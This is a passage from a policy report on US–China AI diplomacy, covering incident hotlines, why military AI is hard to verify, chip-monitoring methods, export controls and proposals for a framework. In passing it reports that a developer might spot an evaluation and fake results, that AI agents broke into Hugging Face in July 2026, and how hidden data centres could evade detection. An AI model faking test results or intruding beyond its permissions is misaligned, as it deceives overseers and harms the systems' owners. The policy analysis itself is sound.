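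The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement was a model for the US–China maritime talks, but it set specific rules from the start, such as not aiming guns at each other's ships in mock attacks. American and Chinese officers got comparable rules only 16 years after their own maritime agreement. Washington proposed the US–Soviet talks in 1968, Moscow accepted in 1970, and negotiators needed only two rounds, according to FAS. The two navies reviewed incidents every year and kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

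The nuclear risk reduction centres have the most routine business. Staff on duty around the clock exchange notices about missile launches and other military matters. In 2013 Washington and Moscow also began using the centres for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the American election. Russia stopped sending notices under the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches, so the centres kept some of their work when a major treaty broke down.

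### What the survivors have in common

The three US–China military arrangements all rest on signed texts, unlike the cyber deal that lapsed. A signed text probably matters less for its legal force than for preserving an agreed format for talks. When Chinese and American officers returned to the maritime talks in 2024, they could use the existing format without their presidents having to negotiate a new one. The cyber dialogue had a schedule too, but the governments promised two meetings a year in 2015 and were recommending only one by the end of 2016.

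An arrangement is also more likely to last if the people running it have a continuing need for it. American and Chinese ships will keep meeting in the South China Sea whoever is president, so their navies always have something to discuss. The ministers in the cyber dialogue had more conflicting duties, since the US Justice Department was asking China's police for help while prosecuting Chinese officers and companies.

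The maritime agreement has also survived because it requires so little of either government. Either one can suspend the talks to make a political point and resume them later, losing almost nothing. The cyber deal was harder to keep because it required China to give up something valuable.

The fact that a hotline has lasted is weak evidence that anyone will answer it in an emergency. The US–China defence link has existed since 2008, but Chinese staff rarely had authority to discuss anything important. The US–Soviet hotline and the nuclear centres carried regular traffic, and both sides had already decided they wanted to hear from each other in a crisis. Their record supports using an AI incident channel for regular minor reports as well as emergencies. What Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 is closest in form to the cyber deal, with separate statements, very senior officials in charge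 and a hotline still to be built.

These conclusions rest on four US–Chinese arrangements and three US–Soviet ones. The cases are not fully independent, since officers review the 2014 rules at meetings under the 1998 agreement. The cyber deal differed from the others because it was unsigned and civilian, and it was the only one to forbid something profitable. A trade war also began within three years of the deal. Any of these could explain why it lapsed. The Soviet cases may also be a poor guide to agreements with China, because the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war in 1962 and both leaders remembered it.

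## Could either side check that the other is keeping its word?

Neither government could reliably check most promises about military AI from outside, and neither is likely to let the other's inspectors examine the relevant computers. Promises not to attack infrastructure would probably be easier to check, because some of the evidence of an attack is in the victim's own networks.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

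Inspectors can count missiles, measure them and watch workers cut them up. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

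Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, say AI has no comparable test. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

Software can also change overnight. Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American drone base and confirm that the software requires an operator to approve every target. That evening the base installs an update that removes the requirement. The drones would look the same, and only someone with access to the new software would know. A ban on a particular model would be no easier to check, because an inspector who watched a technician delete it could not tell how many copies remained elsewhere.

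Civilian and military users may also run the same model, since attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. An inspector who examined only the model would confirm what both governments already know, that it is good at finding flaws, but would not learn whether it was being used for attack or defense.

### How much openness a deal needs

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even when both could save money by doing so. A country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they would then see much more than the banned weapons, including weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of openness would reveal cheating without exposing a country to attack.

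A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows how this works. It leaves out parts of Coe and Vaynman's model, such as the cost of arming and the chance that a secret weapons programme fails.

Let *g* be what a country gains by cheating undetected, *c* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *p* the chance of detection. Its average gain from cheating is (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *c*. The country no longer gains on average when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *c*). If *g* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chance of detection must be at least 75 per cent.

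The second condition is that the inspecting country must not learn secrets worth more to it than the deal. If the deal is worth 2 to it and its inspectors bring home secrets worth more than 2 in a war or an arms race, it would do better to abandon the deal and use the secrets.

| Invented form of inspection | Chance of detection | Average gain from cheating | Value of secrets exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
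| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 1.8 | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Scheduled visits to declared sites | 60% | 0.6 | 1 | Cheating pays |
| Short-notice visits to any site | 80% | −0.2 | 3 | Inspectors learn too much |
| A sensor that answers one question | 80% | −0.2 | 1 | A deal is possible |

The last two rows resemble the INF negotiations. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. It later proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Moscow also came to see the risk as small, and the two governments signed the treaty.

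Countries can sometimes check each other's compliance through spying alone. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. They failed to limit military aircraft, partly because a factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. AI seems more like aircraft than battleships. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but they expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for the same reason.

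Battleships took years to build, which also gave spies many chances to notice them. If one check has a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach, four independent checks have a 76 per cent chance of catching it. A government that changed its software the night before an attack might face only one check, or none.

A government's refusal to admit inspectors doesn't prove that it is breaking an agreement. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded his life, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he was protecting himself from a coup, while American officials assumed he was protecting weapons. Chinese generals might likewise turn American inspectors away from a command centre that was fully complying with an agreement.

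The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is clearly common. Showing that it was decisive each time is harder, partly because records of internal Soviet discussions are scarce. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block deals largely because inspections strict enough to satisfy them are usually too dangerous to accept.

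Detection deters cheating only if violations are punished. In the model, halving *c* to 0.5 raises the necessary chance of detection from 75 to 86 per cent. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

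### Testing four commitments

The table applies the test to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it, the UN norm on infrastructure, and a duty to report incidents, which neither government has yet accepted in a published text. The results are judgements based on Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, not their own findings.

| Commitment | Possible evidence of a breach | What a 75% check might expose | Result |
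|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Launch software, records of exercises, a defector's account | How launch orders reach the crews | Too revealing, but there may be little reason to cheat |
| Human involvement in major operations | Drone wreckage, intercepted signals, command logs | Targets, tactics and weak points | Too revealing |
| No attacks on infrastructure | Malicious code and logs in the victim's networks | Some of the victim's detection methods | Possible for attacks that do damage |
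| Notification of incidents | An intrusion that the victim finds without a warning | Government incident files and unrepaired flaws | Possible for incidents that reach the other country |

**Nuclear use.** Almost all the evidence is inside the nuclear command network. An inspector who could confirm that a person makes the launch decision would probably also learn how the order travels, and therefore how to stop it. No nuclear power would accept that. But *g* may be small, because most leaders have little to gain from letting a machine make their most important decision. With *g* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, the required chance of detection falls to 17 per cent, which spies might achieve without inspections.

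The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if such an attack succeeded. The Western public did not learn about it until the 1990s. A government with the same fear today might see more to gain from automation, and its rivals might not find out for years.

The temptation to cheat is greater in major operations, because forces that don't wait for a person can react faster. After a battle, investigators might find that a captured drone had no radio receiver, or that a swarm changed targets without any message from an operator. Neither discovery would prove that nobody had approved the operation beforehand. The government responsible could produce a signed order, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether an officer wrote it before or after the attack.

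Because China publishes so little about its military rules, the United States would need inspections more than China would. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States pressed for inspections, partly because it was the more open society, and the Soviet Union resisted them. In a negotiation over military AI, the United States could easily press for inspections again and China could resist them.

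**Infrastructure.** The victim of a blackout can search its own computers without asking anyone's permission. It has to establish both that the blackout was an attack and who carried it out. If it has a 95 per cent chance of recognising an attack and then a 60 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, its chance of doing both is 57 per cent, which is too low in the example. If better logs raised the chance of identifying the attacker to 80 per cent, the combined chance would be 76 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how a country can improve its chances of catching a cheat by spending money on its own systems.

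Private companies already do some of this checking. After the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, FireEye saw break-ins on its customers' networks decline. However, a government that publishes its evidence may show the attacker how to avoid detection next time. A promise not to gain hidden access would be much harder to check than a promise not to do damage, because intruders can go unnoticed for years. The Volt Typhoon hackers had access to some American networks for five years.

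**Notification.** A government can check whether the other side is reporting accidents by comparing the intrusions it finds with the warnings it receives. If American investigators traced ten runaway AI agents to China in a year and Beijing had reported one, Washington would have grounds for complaint, though the companies involved might never have told Beijing. The comparison would not detect accidents that stayed within China.

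### What the technical methods can show

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the computer chips used to train large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest overview and describes six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A government could in principle use several at once, so the other side would have to evade all of them to cheat.

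They cover thousands of advanced chips running for several months. That suits a rule about training the most powerful models, but narrow military uses may need far less computing power. Watching the world's largest data centres would not reveal a drone that carries target-recognition software on its own small chip, or hackers who can rent a few machines from an ordinary cloud company.

| Method | Maturity in 2026 | Training of large models | Attacks on infrastructure | Weapons and command |
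|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on where chips are | Possible within about a year | Yes | No | No |
| Meters and training records built into chips | Needs years of development | Yes | No | No |
| Satellite images of data centres | Works for large sites | Yes | No | No |
| Inspections of data centres | Technically possible now | Yes | Only if the attack ran there | Very little |
| Recording a data centre's outside traffic | Research proposal | Yes | Might help trace an attack | Very little |
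| Shared tests of models | Tests exist, but no joint programme | A model's abilities | What a model could do | Only for the version tested |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now, with uncertain results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National intelligence | In use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the new technical methods, location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A chip answers a coded message from a server whose position is known, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on chips' location, users and uses that Washington could introduce in about a year. They think these checks could later help monitor international agreements. Beijing may distrust them because they would first be used to enforce American export controls.

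Methods for checking what a chip has been doing are less advanced. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. He cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Existing software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and other signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Researchers have not systematically tested it against someone trying to disguise the training.

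*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, because they need large and distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government deliberately hid a site, outsiders could not rule out one with as many as 100,000 chips.

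Inspections could make up for some of the missing technology, which is why Scher and Thiergart are hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), provided governments have enough political will. But Coe and Vaynman's objection applies here too, since a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models next to a military customer's data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya proposes a less intrusive option, which is to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, using equipment that would not require both sides to trust the same processor. Cankaya designed the record to check how companies use their chips, but if it worked, investigators might also use it to see whether a cyberattack had come from a particular site.

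Both governments could use shared tests to measure how well a model can hack a simulated power company, but the tests could not show what an intelligence service was doing with the model. Baker and colleagues also point out that tests of public products miss models a developer has never released, and that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the results. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would not by itself give either side access to the other's models.

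National intelligence is the only method both governments already use that could help verify all four commitments. It can also undermine an agreement. An American agency that broke into a Chinese command network to check for human control would look to the Chinese like an attacker preparing for war.

### Promises that nobody can check

Some commitments may be worth having without verification. Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control may not have come, but they point to confidence-building measures as another useful tool. The US-led declaration on military AI, which sets out principles on international law, accountability and human oversight, also has no inspectors.

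Such a promise can change how a government runs its own forces. If a president has publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, a Pentagon lawyer can cite that statement when a contractor offers software that skips a human decision. The promise also gives officials from both countries a shared standard for questioning each other. A Chinese officer could ask how a new American drone kept a person involved, and an evasive answer would give him some reason to suspect that it didn't.

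A public promise can be useful even when a country's president has no wish to cheat. A missile force or a software supplier may want more automation than the president does, and the promise gives the president's staff a reason to say no. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a country with no wish to cheat needs no agreement, but it leaves out these internal disagreements because it treats each country as a single decision-maker.

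Technical experts could also start testing methods before anyone agrees to use them. Camp and Bachman want Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, which has brought technical specialists together before, to help organise unofficial talks with China. American and Chinese engineers could use them to try out a log format or a sensor on ordinary commercial software, without exposing any military system.

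The danger of an unverified promise is false confidence. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An unverified promise is safest when a government would want to keep it even if the other side broke it. The United States would gain nothing by handing its launch decision to a machine because China had done so, and it would lose little by reporting accidents more honestly than Beijing did. A promise to keep humans involved in major operations is riskier, because a fleet that waits for a person's approval could lose to one that does not. Each navy's restraint would then depend on believing that the other was also keeping the promise, with no good way to check.

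## Why do the talks produce so few formal agreements?

Washington and Beijing want different things from talks on AI, and neither wants to slow its own development of the technology. That is probably the main reason they have not agreed to any limits. It does not explain why they have not signed a common text on points where they agree, such as human control of nuclear weapons.

The two governments have issued joint statements on other subjects. They released one on climate change on the eve of the Woodside summit in November 2023. In May 2025 Bessent and He Lifeng, who now lead the AI dialogue, published another in which the two countries agreed to cut tariffs on each other's goods for 90 days. Tariffs are easier to bargain over than AI, because each government can soon see whether the other has cut them and can restore its own if it hasn't.

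The table sets six common explanations against four meetings.

| Explanation | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What came of the meeting* | *Two readouts, no agreement* | *Matching sentences on nuclear weapons* | *Matching announcements of a dialogue and an incident channel* | *Bessent's spoken account of a military understanding* |
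| Different aims | Fits well | Aims overlapped, and they agreed | Broad wording suited both | Both favoured human control but published no shared wording |
| Each expects to win or catch up | Fits | The promise cost neither side its place in the race | The channel cost neither side its place | Fits, since autonomous weapons could be an advantage |
| Taiwan, trade or scandal | They met on the day of new US tariffs | They agreed despite a dispute over Taiwan | They agreed during a trade truce | They met three days after a new chip rule |
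| Armed forces absent | Neither side listed its defence ministry | The presidents agreed anyway | Military talks were separate | Bessent, a civilian, gave the only detailed account |
| Undefined terms | Washington did not explain "misuse" | The narrow wording needed few definitions | They agreed without defining "incident" | Bessent did not define "major" |
| Domestic politics | US election less than six months away | Biden about to leave office | Midterm elections six weeks away | Midterms just over |

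### Different aims

Keaten and Chan reported for the Associated Press that in Geneva the Americans complained about misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions (*In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). ICAS, a Washington research institute that studies US–China relations, described a wider difference, with Washington stressing safety and Beijing stressing "AI for good" and a larger role for the United Nations.

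Formal agreements are hard to reach because Beijing's main request is access to American technology, which Washington thinks would make misuse more likely. Suppose Washington offered to license 100,000 advanced chips if Beijing promised not to use AI to hack power companies. If Beijing later broke the promise, Washington could not take the chips back. Beijing would have doubts too, because the next US president could cancel the remaining licences.

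Differing aims explain well what the two governments have agreed on. In Lima they agreed on something both already wanted, and in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about "risks and benefits", a phrase broad enough for both agendas. Differing aims are a weaker explanation for why the governments published separate accounts of what they agreed in Lima.

### The dispute over chips

The two governments have argued over American export controls throughout the talks. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan had said the United States needed to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Washington justified the controls mainly by China's military use of AI, but Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold back its economy.

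The 2022 rule covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so the American company Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. Washington banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia then produced a weaker chip, the H20. On 2 December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima summit, Washington tightened the controls again. The next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

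Trump has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He thought Chinese companies were trying to build their own supply and were probably many years behind.

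Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, so the lack of orders suggests that Beijing wants to end its dependence on American chips as well as the restrictions on them. If so, American negotiators could get less in return for an export licence than they expect.

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing power this way was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a new rule restricting remote access, and it filed the rule the next day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives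 the effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to give certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. These companies are based in, or ultimately owned from, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission if it later takes on such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies that meet certain conditions.

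The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. Sites that small would be hard to identify by satellite, so enforcement will depend largely on data centres checking who owns their customers.

BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so Beijing is talking to a department that is responsible for the newest restriction.

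On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new US chip rule and said it departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chip* reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Neither ministry specified which understanding it meant, and without a signed text outsiders cannot check whether the rule broke a promise.

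*China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Beijing had made a similar complaint in June, when the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip controls. Three months later, the two governments announced the incident channel. In November, Xi met Trump two days after the threat of countermeasures, and the following week Beijing extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban. Beijing could have let the suspension end if it had wanted to retaliate quickly.

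The two governments may also bargain over the rule. BIS can still change it and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, nine days after the trade truce expires.

**Accusations of copying.** Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. It is a common way to make small models, but American developers forbid competitors to do it with theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale. Beijing rejects such accusations.

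This dispute could affect the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. Sharing a list of test questions reveals little. But a Chinese laboratory with enough access to run thousands of tests on an unreleased American model could also use that access to copy it, so American companies would probably refuse to grant it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the November rule came out. *The New York Times* had reported that he had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised, and China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", according to *The Straits Times*. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. It may still have affected the talks indirectly, since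 Morrison Foerster says that when the rule came out, chip smuggling was drawing worldwide attention and Congress was predicted to ask tough questions.

### Neither government wants to slow down

Trump has bluntly rejected limits on AI. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. In Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports.

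Trump's other remarks were softer. Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times story *Bessent*, quotes him as saying after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements are compatible if Trump means to accept small safety measures that he has negotiated himself and reject anything that would make American companies lose their lead. In that case, he might accept an incident channel but would be very unlikely to accept a limit on how powerful models may become.

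Xi sounds more cautious. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts his insistence on human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity. But China's plans do not allow for a slowdown either. Beijing wants AI to be controllable while it spreads through the economy as fast as possible. In August 2025 its State Council set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

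Some American politicians want to stop advanced AI development, but nobody with that view leads either delegation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause it and ban artificial superintelligence.

Optimism about the AI race gives both governments a reason to wait. Suppose American officials expect their lead over China to double by 2028, while Chinese officials expect to have caught up by then. They can't both be right, but both would expect better terms in 2028 than now. A serious failure, or evidence that the gap had stopped changing, might change their minds.

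This reasoning applies to limits on powerful models and weapons, but much less to reporting accidents, because a country does not lose its lead by telling a rival that an AI agent has entered a hospital's network. The four meetings mostly follow this pattern. The governments published matching language on nuclear launch decisions and incidents, where a promise puts them at little disadvantage in the race, but none on autonomous military action, where the disadvantage could be large.

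### Taiwan, trade and scandal

RSIS warned after the Geneva meeting that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. But the four meetings show that the two governments can discuss AI despite serious disputes over other issues. On the day of the Geneva talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a 100 per cent tariff on electric cars. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons came four months after Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks over Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Global Times, and also called for more coordination on AI safety.

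This test is flawed because all four meetings took place, and the effect of disputes over Taiwan and trade is more likely to show in meetings that governments cancel or never arrange. The second Geneva round never happened, and there is no public record of the round due on 27 November 2026. The American election explains the missing Geneva round at least as well as any dispute does, and the November case is still unclear. Disputes like these therefore seem to affect when the two governments meet more than what they sign.

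The Shenzhen summit may also be a poor test of AI talks in particular. American officials had said beforehand that there would be no announcement on mutual tariff cuts, which they left for Miami. The summit produced little on trade, so the lack of a text on AI may partly be because neither side planned to finish anything there. However, Trump and Xi did join Putin in issuing a written declaration on nuclear war.

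### The people and the words

Neither government has named a defence official as a participant in the AI dialogue. This would explain why the talks have produced no rules for drones or missile defences, since treasury officials cannot easily work out when a ship's captain should have to approve firing a weapon. It does not explain the lack of a signed general promise, because the two presidents command their armed forces and could make one themselves. In Lima they endorsed human control of nuclear weapons without announcing any military negotiations on it.

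Putting military officers in charge of the talks wouldn't guarantee a written agreement quickly either, since the two militaries were still working on their own memorandum on accident prevention in November 2026.

Undefined terms cause confusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks in Thailand, said it took his side a while to understand that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, according to ICAS. Yet vague terms also help negotiators. In September 2026 the governments were able to announce a channel for AI incidents within days partly because they did not define "incident". Had they first tried to decide whether a quiet intrusion into a power company counted, they might have announced nothing. They will still have to agree on a definition before anyone can use the channel reliably.

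### The Senate and domestic politics

Treaties are hard to pass because they need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests. In 2010 it approved the New START treaty with Russia by 71 to 26, only six votes more than the required two-thirds. An agreement with China on AI would probably be harder to pass, because senators of both parties want to restrict China's access to the technology.

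US treaties need Senate approval, which explains why nobody has proposed an AI treaty with much conviction. But the governments could sign a memorandum on AI without a Senate vote, and the approval requirement doesn't explain why they haven't. Neither the 1998 maritime agreement nor the 2014 military memoranda went to the Senate.

Elections don't explain the pattern well either. When Biden met Xi in Lima, he was about to leave office and faced no further election. Trump hosted Xi six weeks before the midterm elections, in which the Republicans suffered losses, and met him again two weeks after them. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the midterm result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. The two governments signed nothing on AI at any of these meetings.

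Domestic politics probably has its largest effect on the chip controls. A president who relaxed them to get an agreement could be accused of selling out to China, whereas tightening them draws complaints mainly from chip companies and Beijing. Congress could also write some limits into American law without an agreement with China. According to Frudd, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but neither had passed by late November.

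### Do signed texts measure the right thing?

Some supporters of the talks think formal agreements are the wrong measure of success, because governments hold dialogues to learn what the other side fears and to explain their own actions, and neither requires a signature. Neither government expected a tangible result from the Geneva meeting, but RSIS still saw value in it as a precedent. The White House described the new dialogue as an exchange of views, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Analysts told CBS News that the September summit mattered because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

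Earlier agreements give this view some support. The Lima statement changed little in practice, and Chinese hacking began to fall more than a year before the 2015 deal on commercial theft. Negotiating exact wording can also make officials more guarded, because anything they admit may turn up in a draft.

But if signatures don't count, it becomes hard for a dialogue to fail. Officials can call almost any meeting "candid and constructive", and nobody outside the room can contradict them. Supporters therefore need to say what else would count as success. Without a signed text, these would be good signs:

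1. **Contact between summits.** Technical staff exchange questions in months when no presidential meeting is due.
2. **A change at home.** One government adopts a safety test or reporting rule after learning how the other uses it.
3. **A question before an accusation.** American investigators trace an AI agent in a water utility to a Chinese company, and Washington asks Beijing about it privately before blaming the Chinese state.
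4. **Fewer surprises.** Officials tell their counterparts about a new policy or a major military test before announcing it.
5. **Better predictions.** Officials who attended the talks forecast the other government's reactions more accurately than colleagues who did not.

The third sign would be the strongest, because waiting is politically damaging when the public is demanding a response. The second is easier for outsiders to observe, but they could mistake a coincidence for influence, since American and Chinese regulators read the same research.

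There is little public evidence of any of these signs so far. Shanahan's discovery about definitions is an example of learning without an agreement, but it came from unofficial talks. The November chip rule could have provided an example of the fourth sign, but neither government has said whether Bessent's team warned He Lifeng's that it was coming. Beijing's public anger does not prove that the rule came as a surprise, because a government can protest something it already knew about. Much of the best evidence would stay secret for years, including evidence of any crisis that a private call prevented.

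Failure might be easier to see than success. For example, if Beijing knew for days that a Chinese company's AI agent was inside an American power grid, and Washington first heard about it from a newspaper, the dialogue would have failed at its stated purpose, however well the meetings had gone.

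## What would a lasting framework need, and how likely is it?

Proposals for a US–China framework on AI range from a duty desk in each capital to binding limits on weapons and on the most advanced systems. The modest proposals are easier to agree on but would prevent less harm.

### The narrow design: a channel and regular talks

Karson and Koh want the governments to start with the incident channel and regular exchanges between technical staff. They argue that existing hotlines and embassy contacts lack the necessary speed, expertise, procedures and resilience. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also call for a habit of talking before an emergency. In The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, ranks incident management as the most feasible kind of cooperation.

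This design could start with a few officials and a short list of contacts, and neither government would lose its place in the AI race by adopting it. It would help even if the two governments never trusted each other, because a victim can check an internet address no matter who supplies it.

Georgetown researcher Sam Bresnick makes the main argument against the channel in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). He thinks it is unlikely to be useful because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. The record supports him. Calls went unanswered in 2001 and 2023, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* adds that China pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

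Bresnick's objection is strongest for emergencies that involve national pride or military secrets. It is weaker for a routine notice that a company's AI agent has entered a university server, because Chinese officials would not need their leaders to settle a political position first. He supports the talks themselves, and told VOA that a conversation about risks was the "low-hanging fruit".

A channel also does nothing to prevent accidents. Gilad Abiri (2026) points out in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that a reporting system starts working only after something has gone wrong. If the channel had existed in July 2026, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face.

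### The middle design: promises about targets, and shared tests

The middle design adds pledges not to use AI against civilian infrastructure or nuclear command networks, and an exchange of model-testing methods. Most of its advocates support only one part of it. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports some hope for agreements on weaponization and keeping AI systems from damaging critical infrastructure. In 2021, scholars from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies jointly recommended restraint in hacking nuclear command networks. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing methods. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* calls for shared ways of keeping AI agents under control.

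The best argument for the pledges is that an attack on these systems could also hurt the attacker. A government that lost contact with its nuclear forces might fear a strike was coming and use its weapons while it still could. Economic damage would spread too. Tech Policy Press cites a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing could have worldwide effects similar to those of the Covid-19 pandemic.

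American officials also have a selfish reason to help Chinese developers test their models. According to Tech Policy Press, a recent evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. Anyone in the United States can download an open Chinese model, so better safeguards in China would protect Americans. The Indian Express notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, supports cooperation on evaluation methods.

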